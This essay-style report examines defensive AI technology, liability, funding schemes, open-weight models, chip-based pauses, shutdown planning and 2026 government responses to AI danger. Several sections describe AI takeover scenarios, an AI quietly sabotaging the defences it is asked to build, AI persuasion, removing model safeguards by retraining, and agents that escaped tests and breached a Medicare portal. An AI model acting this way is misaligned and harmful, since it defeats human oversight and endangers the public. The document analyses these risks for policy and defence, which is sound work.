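Prediction markets are meant to warn people early. A contract pays a dollar if, say, a city records 10,000 cases of a disease, and a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. Anyone with better information can profit by trading until the price reflects it. These markets probably work less well for the largest dangers. If the event would destroy the financial system, a winning contract may be worthless, so few people will bother to buy one.

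### Who should pay when an AI does harm?

Buterin is wary of detailed AI rules because they go out of date quickly. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He prefers liability, which lets victims sue whoever caused the damage and doesn't depend on a cost threshold.

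| Who is liable | What they gain from doing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | choosing AI that follows their instructions closely | some are anonymous or too poor to pay |
| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | monitoring use and blocking dangerous requests | people can run open-weight models without a deployer |
| Developers | testing models and building in safeguards | they may respond by closing models or shutting out whole countries |
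| Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks | securing computers, laboratories and machines | they may be victims themselves |

Buterin prefers to make users liable, because this gives developers less reason to spy on customers or keep their models secret. He expects user liability to affect developers anyway, since most of their customers have money to lose and would demand products that don't get them sued. For harms that users can't pay for, he would also hold deployers and developers liable, roughly in proportion to the control they keep over a model.

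His most original proposal is to make companies liable for harm done with their hijacked equipment. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance each year of taking over a company's laboratory robots, which would cost the company $2 million and the public $48 million. An upgrade that cut the chance to 0.2% would save the company an expected $16,000 a year if it paid only for its own losses, but $400,000 if it also had to pay for the public's. A liable company would therefore buy a $100,000 upgrade that it would otherwise refuse. Hospitals, water plants and data centres would all have the same incentive, without inspections.

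The incentive created by liability weakens as the harm grows. A company with $20 million can't lose more than that, even if its robots help to kill a million people. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate disasters, but no insurer could cover the largest ones. Liability could also work against Buterin's larger aim of decentralisation, because small firms that can't secure their own machines might rent them from Amazon or Microsoft, leaving two or three companies running even more of the world's computers. Buterin concedes that liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

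### Paying for what nobody can sell

A public good is something that people can use without paying and without leaving less for others, such as a published vaccine design. Suppose a repair to a free program costs $20,000 and is worth $5 to each of its 10,000 users. Together they would gain $30,000 after paying for the repair, but no single user would pay for it alone, and each can hope that the others will. OpenSSL, free software that encrypted much of the web, used to receive about $2,000 a year in donations. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that exposed the memory of hundreds of thousands of servers. Large technology companies then pledged millions of dollars.

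Bengio and colleagues likewise expect underinvestment in resilience, because its benefits are spread so widely. Decentralised defence is even harder to fund, because many businesses make money by controlling access to something, and Buterin wants nobody to have that control.

Quadratic funding, which Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, is one way to pay for such projects. A sponsor tops up small donations, and projects with many donors get the most. If donor $i$ gives $c_i$, the project should receive

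$$F=\Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2.$$

Suppose three projects collect donations and the sponsor has $354, which is half of what the formula calls for. All amounts are in dollars.

| Project | Donations | Formula gives | Top-up needed | Top-up paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-tester design | 25 people give 1 each | 25² = 625 | 600 | 300 |
| Software repair | 4 people give 9 each | (4 × 3)² = 144 | 108 | 54 |
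| Vaccine guide | 1 person gives 25 | 5² = 25 | 0 | 0 |

The square comes from asking when donors would stop giving. Let $v_i$ be what one more dollar for the project is worth to donor $i$. They stop when their last dollar, including the top-up it attracts, brings them exactly a dollar of benefit:

$$v_i\,\frac{\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}}{\sqrt{c_i}}=1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i v_i=1.$$

At that point, another dollar for the project would be worth one dollar to all the donors combined, so an ideal funder would stop there. This result assumes that the sponsor can pay the full top-up and that donors don't cheat. If the vaccine guide's donor opened 25 accounts and gave one dollar from each, the top-up would rise from nothing to 600 dollars. Someone therefore has to check that each donor is a different person. A zero-knowledge proof could do this without revealing who they are.

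Even honest donors mostly support projects they have heard of. Buterin acknowledges the criticism that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest, which neglects obscure software that other projects depend on. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors compare two projects that contributed to a third. This is easier than estimating a project's value to humanity, which he doesn't trust jurors to do because people in a well-known experiment offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. For example, jurors might decide that 60% of a messaging app's value comes from two code libraries, one twice as important as the other. A $1,000 grant would then give the app $400 and the libraries $400 and $200.

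No jury could compare every pair, so anyone may submit an AI model that estimates the remaining comparisons, and the scheme gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers. A small jury can therefore guide funding on a large scale, but whoever picks the jurors has a good deal of influence over the money.

### What exists in 2026

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has become one of the main funders of his own d/acc programme. According to TodayOnChain, he committed 16,384 units of ether, then worth about $45 million, to open-source software, secure hardware and biotechnology. At the price that EconoTimes gave on 5 December, the same amount would be worth about $22 million, which makes ether an unreliable way to finance a vaccine laboratory. Defensive technology also has a start-up programme, "def/acc at EF", which 80,000 Hours has promoted. But in *The d/acc Ecosystem*,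 written for the quadratic-funding platform Gitcoin, Owocki (2026) says that d/acc "has a funding problem" and still needs people to map and vet its projects.

Public and corporate programmes were also small in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues surveyed them. The UK AI Security Institute had awarded grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting societal systems, totalling up to £4 million. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint fund of $2 million. By comparison, OpenAI's planned Stargate data centres involve pledges of $500 billion. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience, so funding could grow substantially if much of that money goes to resilience.

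Spending on these defences is easier to measure than their effectiveness. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is still at an early stage. Better evidence need not be expensive. Researchers learned more about DNA screening by placing 38 orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus than anyone could from the suppliers' written policies.

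### Do open-weight models help defenders?

In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports their argument that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Organisations can also run open-weight models without sharing their data. That would suit a hospital with ageing software, which may never get access to a restricted model like Claude Mythos Preview. The signatories admitted that nobody can recall a model once it is public.

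Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest has taken over this debate on all sides. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips if more organisations run their own models. Such interests are a good reason to examine the signatories' argument closely, but the argument may still be right.

However, criminals can download the same models as defenders. Bengio and colleagues explain that anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model about ten times more resistant to such retraining than adding defences afterwards, though it may make the model worse at legitimate work.

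Who gains most depends on who acts first and how fast repairs spread. Suppose a model can find 45 of the 50 flaws in a program. If the program's makers use it first and repair all 45, criminals with the same model will find nothing. But if repairs take 30 days to reach users and criminals need 3 days to build an attack, users are exposed for 27 days. In biology the delay is much longer. Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, compare the human body to computer code with vulnerabilities that AI could help people exploit. But the body can't be updated overnight, so the case for open weights is much weaker for models that could help design a pathogen.

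In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander stays neutral on open weights. He thinks they could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", but he doesn't expect them to be sustainable. He takes some comfort from the fact that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones, which would give the makers of closed models time to warn everyone and prepare.

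That lead may not last. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the gap had narrowed over the previous year, and put it at less than a year on prominent tests. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a weaker model can catch up if it gets more computing time on each question. With one technique for using that extra time, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini.

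Alexander expects that criminals will eventually do serious damage with an open model and that the government "will go into panic mode and ban everything". This repeats the disaster claim that weak defence leads to control. He would still wait, because he thinks a campaign for an early ban would fail and that defenders might do better than he expects. Waiting seems reasonable for hacking, where small attacks are common and would give some warning, but it is much riskier for pathogens. Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare that AI could go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold before anybody tries one.

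Buterin sympathises with open-weight developers but has also suggested a middle option between open and closed weights. EconoTimes describes a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights among several jurisdictions, so that no single organisation could easily control all the weights. The governments involved would have to trust one another enough to set it up.

### What still needs a state?

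Many computing defences help whoever adopts them. A company with offline backups can recover from an attack even if its competitors have none. Voluntary efforts can also spread a defence widely. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began giving websites free encryption certificates in 2015, and the share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% to about 80% in roughly five years. No law required this, but a few private companies, including Google and Mozilla, had enough power to push every website towards encryption by having their browsers label unencrypted pages as insecure.

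Stockpiles are different, because a company that stores antibiotics in case of an attack earns nothing from them in a normal year. If an attack came, it could expect the government to cap the price or seize the stock. A government therefore nearly always has to pay for the antibiotics in advance. India also paid in advance for Corbevax, and American taxpayers funded both the helicopter test and the AI Cyber Challenge. Although Buterin's tools may not need a central operator, several of them would hardly exist without government funding.

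Governments have to set standards when careless firms can undercut careful ones. Screening DNA orders costs money, and a supplier that does it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Goemans and colleagues note that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. The suppliers do the checking, so no government agency has to read every order. Privately funded customers can still use suppliers that don't screen, and closing that gap would take a law that covers everyone.

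Governments may also have to coordinate defences that depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays, which the airports couldn't fix, kept airline staff from getting to work.

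## Would better defences weaken the case for pausing AI?

People who want to pause AI usually fear either misuse, in which criminals, terrorists or armies use AI to do harm, or loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can't stop or correct them. Better defences weaken the case for a pause more when the danger is misuse, because societies have long experience of defending themselves against other people, but no experience of defending themselves against something that might be cleverer than they are and might also be building their defences.

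### Adapting to misuse

A government that fears misuse can try to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, which policy writers call nonproliferation, or it can prepare for when everyone has it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call for far more preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They describe harm as a chain in which a company develops a capability, people get access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions act on development and access, while adaptation acts on the later steps.

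Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding employees' contact details. It can make the emails less likely to work by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can also limit the damage after a theft by keeping false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer can't tell which designs are real. None of these measures weakens the AI model for honest users.

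Restriction also gets harder as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and that another company offered the same performance two years later for a tenth of the price. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains that a government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to keep one fixed ability away from terrorists, such as helping a novice make smallpox, it has to watch everyone who can afford that ability, and that group keeps growing. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

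Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed data on more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given test score fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also simulated fraud, disinformation and voice-cloning campaigns and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware. The ordinary research and business tasks in the study needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns, so a limit on computing strict enough to stop the campaigns would also block those tasks.

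Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the moment when experts can see a dangerous ability coming and the moment when anyone can obtain it. Suppose defenders need $D$ months to prepare, the buffer lasts $B$ months, and a pause or restriction adds another $t$. Society is then exposed for

$$E=\max(0,\;D-B-t)$$

months. If hospitals need 18 months to secure their computers and the buffer is 6, they are exposed for a year. A six-month delay would halve that, and so would finishing the work six months sooner. In this sense defence really can replace a pause. But if nobody is securing the hospitals, a delay only postpones the attacks. Toner supports short delays as a way to lengthen the buffer, provided that defenders use the time.

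Cybersecurity offers the best evidence for adaptation. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone can download them, but they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The early internet was much less secure, and teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan think a government that had relied on nonproliferation alone would suffer badly if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, because it would have no other defences in place. *AI as Normal Technology*, their earlier essay for the institute, had already made resilience the main answer to catastrophic risk.

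### When an attack outruns the defence

Vaccines reach people far more slowly than software patches reach computers. Scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. By the end of 2021, only about half the world's people were fully vaccinated. Someone who released a pathogen would not need clinical trials or refrigerated lorries, because infected people would spread it.

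If infections doubled every three days, a single case would take 33 doublings, or 99 days, to pass eight billion. Real outbreaks slow down as fewer people remain to infect, but even a vaccine developed in 100 days could come very late. An attacker who infected 1,000 people at the start would skip ten doublings, or about a month. But if clean air and quick tests stretched the doubling time to nine days, the 33 doublings would take 297 days. The most valuable defences against a fast pathogen are therefore those in place before it arrives.

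This is a large part of why Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about what they call defensive acceleration. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI work. They consider a world much like today's, where governments regulate AI lightly and powerful models eventually reach terrorists. Threats of retaliation won't deter a terrorist who expects to die, so society would have to block every kind of weapon. With five kinds and an independent 90% chance of blocking each, society would have a 59% chance of blocking them all. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. They grant that defence could avoid some of the risks.

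Buterin has argued that strong defences in one field can make up for weak ones in another. Cannons made castles obsolete, for instance, but it isn't clear that war as a whole now favours the attacker. His argument is reasonable for armies, which have to win overall. But a terrorist needs only one weapon that works, so secure software wouldn't make up for weak defences against disease.

For fraud and most hacking, adaptation looks like the better policy. For models that could help someone design a pathogen, the case for delay remains strong until the filters, tests and vaccine factories exist. Toner also concedes that she doesn't much like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

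### Could defences stop a rogue AI?

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario called *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, a superintelligent AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the rapid progress for the sake of argument but asks why only the attacker benefits from it. In the same scenario, people should have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in our buildings.

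Buterin considers the same three routes that guide his choice of defences: plague, hacking and persuasion. Against plague, he suggests that better air could cut transmission fourfold, instant testing and quarantine threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it 18-fold. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so measles would stop spreading or nearly stop. But the result depends heavily on the fourfold figure. A year earlier, Buterin had told 80,000 Hours that filters might halve the spread, which would reduce the combined factor to 9 and leave each measles case leading to between 1.3 and 2 others. The trials in Australian care homes found a much smaller benefit than either estimate. Buterin could fairly answer that he is describing the technology of 2030, but that means nobody can test his figures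 yet.

He expects defence to beat hacking in the long run, because developers with good enough AI could find every serious flaw before releasing a program. He admits that many security experts are more pessimistic. To guard against persuasion, he wants people, starting with politicians, officials and programmers, to have their own AI that checks what other AIs tell them.

Buterin argues only that an AI which already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. For defences to deter it this way, local authorities must run their own physical defences, the AI must be unable to disable every country's defences at once, and people must still want to defend themselves. Even so, he wants to slow AI down, because he thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous again in thirty.

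### What if the AI builds the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025) accepts much of this in his LessWrong reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular plan, such as a bioweapon attack, and that building one dominant AI is a dangerous goal. His main objection is that the only systems clever enough to build the defences may be the ones people need defending from. If a company wrongly trusted its AI and asked it for defensive projects, the AI could fund dozens of them but neglect the few that would have stopped it.

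Tom Davidson, another participant, suggests a test. The company could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas and human experts for theirs, then investigate if the AI had left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubts that employees would agree on whether an omission showed malice or just a different opinion. The test also wouldn't detect a hidden flaw in a defence that the AI had proposed and then built.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how much a six-month lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thinks six months is small compared with the years it takes to build infrastructure. Each could be right about a different kind of threat, since six months might decide a contest between hackers but hardly affect the number of air filters in a city. Buterin accepts that defence may fail once one developer is far ahead, so his argument needs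 several developers near the front, at least one of which has an AI loyal to people. Lukas Finnveden adds in the same discussion that several hostile AIs might cooperate and share the gains.

Abram Demski objects that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any we can think of, so blocking three routes may achieve little. Nobody can disprove this by listing more routes. But an unknown method would still need electricity, computers and some way to act on the physical world, and people may be able to control those without guessing the method.

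Persuasion may be the hardest threat to defend against. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, points out that developers can easily measure whether an AI has changed somebody's mind, so they can train an AI to do it. Training an AI to protect people from manipulation is harder, because someone first has to say where useful advice ends and manipulation begins. Buterin's checker could warn you about a fake bank website, where there is a right answer, but it would have much more trouble with a subtle argument about whether to trust an AI.

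Finally, there may not be enough time to build better defences. Buterin regards this as the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later, nobody will have rebuilt the world's software and ventilation by then. He answered by proposing ways to slow AI down.

### The case for prohibition

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that superintelligent systems would be able to overpower any country's security forces, and that no method in sight would keep them under control. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a similar case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only with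 companies' consent, and concludes that it "cannot defend us" against a superintelligence that somebody has already built.

Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban by watching the same narrow chip industry that the "hardwired pause" would rely on. Data centres would also be hard to hide, since they use as much power as small cities and show up on satellite images. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, but they are describing what it takes to copy an existing ability, while Miotti is describing what it takes to build the world's most advanced system. Toner's distinction between the two explains most of the apparent disagreement.

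However, Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. This is a reason to act quickly, as he argues, but it also means that a ban that starts with monitoring a few dozen data centres would later require monitoring many more people, as in Toner's story about uranium. A halt on research and chip production would slow that process, though probably not stop it. Barnett and Scher say a halt might have to last decades, and even in their preferred scenario they rate the risk of bad lock-in, such as a permanent authoritarian regime, as medium. They give light regulation the same rating and an American project to dominate AI a higher one.

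A prohibition would be easier to keep within limits if the world were becoming harder to attack. If software, laboratories and power stations were secure, a small group that broke the ban could do less harm, and inspectors wouldn't need to catch every such group. Nick Bostrom's "freedom tag", a surveillance device that everyone would wear, followed from the opposite assumption, that society couldn't tolerate a single failure.

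### A pause built into the chips

Buterin prefers to make people liable for the harm their AI does. If that isn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. It could work like this:

1. Manufacturers put a security chip in every industrial AI processor. The chip can recognise the digital signatures of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
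2. Each week, all three bodies sign a message that permits processors to run for another week.
3. Every processor goes online, collects the signatures and checks them.
4. If any signature is missing, the processors stop.

The message doesn't name any particular machine, so the three bodies can't authorise one processor without authorising all of them. A government would find it hard to exempt its own army, which is the danger that liability couldn't address. Laptops and games consoles wouldn't need the chip, and developers could work much as they do now until an emergency came.

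The rule makes stopping easy because any one of the three bodies can do it. Suppose each body had a 2% chance each year of wrongly withholding its signature, perhaps because of a hack or a political dispute. The chance of an unjustified worldwide stop would be about 6% a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to about 0.1%, but two corrupt bodies could then keep dangerous machines running. The scheme does give these bodies concentrated but limited power. They could threaten everyone with a shutdown, but they couldn't use the switch to give one country a lead.

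The effect of a stop would also fade. If the size of model needed for a given score falls tenfold each year, as Puri's figure suggests, developers could make up for a 90% cut in computing in one year and a 99% cut in two. That figure is very rough because it comes from small open models with modest scores, and a shortage of computing would slow research. Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, since work that needs a supercomputer today may need only a laptop in five years. The extra time has to go into defence, and he thinks a year of preparing as if for war could be worth a century of complacent work.

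Supporters of a longer slowdown make the same connection. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo saying that delay "gives society more time to prepare". In his team's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify. According to Rodriguez and Cox, superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Buterin says the secure hardware needed for defence would also help inspectors check such a treaty. The weekly signatures depend on that kind of hardware, because a country that could secretly remove the security chip would ignore them.

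### Making a shutdown survivable

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers what people could do after an AI escapes their control. Regaining control might be extremely costly or impossible, and Gruetzemacher wants to make it possible in as many cases as he can, even if it is costly. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission built into the hardware. Power stations could keep physical switches that hackers cannot override, and restarting them could require two people in the room. These measures partly answer Demski, because defenders don't have to guess the AI's plan, but an AI could still try to persuade the people who control the permissions and switches.

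He describes three levels of response. At the lowest, staff isolate or switch off systems in a single data centre. At the next, governments shut down groups of data centres or parts of the internet. At the highest, they cut off power and industrial production, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. A leader who isn't sure the danger is real will hesitate to do that, perhaps for too long.

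Suppose a shutdown would cost $S$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ if the danger were real. Ordering it is worthwhile if the probability $q$ that the danger is real satisfies

$$q>\frac{S}{L}.$$

If a shutdown would cost $5 trillion and the catastrophe it would prevent would cost $50 trillion, a leader should order the shutdown when the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. With food reserves, backup power and hospitals that can work offline, the shutdown might cost only $1 trillion, and the threshold would fall to 2%. An AI weighing up an attack would also have more reason to believe that people would go through with a shutdown.

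So this kind of protection makes leaders more willing to impose emergency controls, whereas filtered air makes a lockdown less necessary. It could also lead to more shutdowns over false alarms, but each would do less harm, and people who can feed themselves and keep warm are better able to insist that a shutdown end. Gruetzemacher himself says that a recovery which concentrates power would be inadequate.

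A small precedent is the December 2015 attack in which hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within about six hours because the old manual switches still worked. Replacing those switches with software might have made the grid more efficient in normal operation, but it would have removed this fallback.

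Gruetzemacher presents resilience as politically easier to achieve than a pause. Resilience would also make a pause easier. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers could manage for a year with much less AI, governments could use Buterin's switch without causing a second disaster. Otherwise, few leaders would dare to use it, even with good evidence of danger.

### Does protection make people careless?

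People who feel protected sometimes take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation, but this usually doesn't cancel the benefit of the protection. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that American car-safety rules had saved no lives overall, because drivers had become more reckless. In a Munich study, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than colleagues without them and had about as many accidents. But when Cohen and Einav studied American seat-belt laws in 2003, they found that belts saved lives, with no significant sign of more careless driving. In the Bangladeshi mask trial, people in villages with the mask campaign kept further apart than people in villages without it.

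Levees are a more worrying example, because the extra risk comes from where people build and lasts for decades. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government planned better levees. According to the planning scholar Raymond Burby, the Army engineers expected 79% of the economic benefits to come from new building on land the levees made usable, and only 21% from protecting existing buildings. In 2005 the defences failed during Hurricane Katrina, and about 80% of the city flooded.

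Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, and developers then raise the value of the property behind it from $100 million to $500 million. The expected yearly loss still halves, from $5 million to $2.5 million, but each flood destroys five times as much.

Something similar could happen with AI. A government that trusted its cyber-defences might let AI run the electricity grid, the banks and the army, and a company might release a more dangerous model because it expected others to cope. Successful attacks would be rarer, but the worst one would do more damage. New Orleans could have avoided much of the loss by keeping some of the land empty. The equivalent for AI would be to limit what it controls until people have tested the defences and can run these systems without it.

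Restrictions can make people complacent too. If everyone believes a treaty has stopped dangerous AI, hospitals have less reason to secure their computers and would be badly exposed if someone broke the treaty. Kapoor and Narayanan describe this danger when they warn of greater damage once "the dam eventually breaks".

### Do people need small disasters as warnings?

Preventing small disasters might keep a society from learning to fear large ones. The Rhine flooded Cologne in December 1993 and again in January 1995. The water rose to about the same height both times, but the second flood did roughly half the damage because people had prepared. If a levee had stopped the first flood, they might have been no better prepared for the second. Similarly, defences that quietly stop every minor AI attack could leave governments unwilling to pause when they should.

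But people don't reliably learn from disasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Barnett and Scher work, complained in July 2025, in the discussion of Buterin's essay, that even Covid-19 hadn't led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He overstated the case, because the American government had suspended funding for the most dangerous of these experiments two months earlier, but that was more than five years after the pandemic began. People can also learn the wrong lesson. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the government spent billions on biodefence, and many more laboratories began to handle dangerous pathogens. The FBI later concluded that the anthrax had come from one of the government's own laboratories.

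*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti's September 2026 article in Time, calls for a ban now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". With loss of control, the first unmistakable warning might come too late to act on. In any case, it would be perverse to leave hospitals open to attack so that voters could learn from the results.

Near misses can provide the warning instead, if people hear about and understand them. In experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who had escaped harm often became more willing to take risks, but became more cautious when they could see how easily things could have gone wrong. A company that announces only that it blocked an attack may therefore encourage complacency, which it might prevent by also explaining how close the attackers came.

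Near misses have led to a pause before. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill. That October the government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017.

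## How have governments responded to AI danger in 2026?

American officials paused the influenza experiments in 2014 after accidents that made nobody ill. In 2026 AI models escaped from tests and broke into outside computer systems, and officials again had to decide how much control a warning justified. Some acted because of such incidents, others because AI had shown a new capability or because experts forecast something worse. The difference matters for the claim that preventing disasters also prevents the growth of power, because officials can still act on forecasts even if better defences prevent incidents.

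| Date in 2026 | Action | Status on 5 December | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Federal order on early government access to models | in force, but voluntary for developers | capability: AI's skill at hacking |
| 12 June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | withdrawn on 30 June | capability: a reported way around safeguards |
| 18 September | Californian executive order on AI safety | in force | incidents |
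| 18 November | Californian recommendations, including emergency shutdowns | proposal | incidents, and a forecast of worse ones |
| 2 December | Senator Bernie Sanders's call to treat AI as a national emergency | speech with no legal force | forecast: people losing control of AI |

### An invitation, then a ban

In June, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, less than two months after Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, connect the order to growing attention to the hacking abilities of the most advanced models. Trump told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received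 it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test. The order expressly rules out using the scheme to require licences for new models.

Worries about competition kept the scheme light. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed signing a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

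Much of the order is about protection. Trump gave officials 30 days to strengthen the government's computers and to set up a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. They also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. Anthropic's restricted release in April had mostly left out organisations like these.

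Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took a much harsher step, ordering Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week, but had allowed only a small number of organisations to use the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for everyone to comply.

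The department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The department can send such a letter without a vote or public consultation. Export laws normally govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply them to people who merely use a model. Trump had promised not to require licences, but that promise covered only the early-access scheme, and the department was relying on a different law.

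The official reason was a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that Anthropic had already declined a request to pause the release, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Anthropic, however, understood the concern to be about Fable. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Neither account mentions an attack on anyone.

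Anthropic also said that other public models could find the same flaws. If so, the ban prevented little harm, since an attacker could have used another model, and it took a useful tool away from people who repair software. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published its order. Outsiders therefore could not easily check either side's account. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the ban.

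Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records that the department withdrew the controls on 30 June. The models returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it was not immediately clear what had changed officials' minds. The ban lasted 18 days, which counts against a simple ratchet, in which governments never give up controls they have imposed. The precedent may last much longer, because future presidents now know that a letter can be enough to withdraw an AI model. Roosevelt used a law from the First World War to close the banks in 1933.

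The 30-day deadline for the new defences fell on 2 July, two days after the ban ended. Officials restricted the models before most of the defences were due, so nobody found out whether those defences would have made the ban seem unnecessary.

### What followed from the misbehaving agents?

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots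 AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

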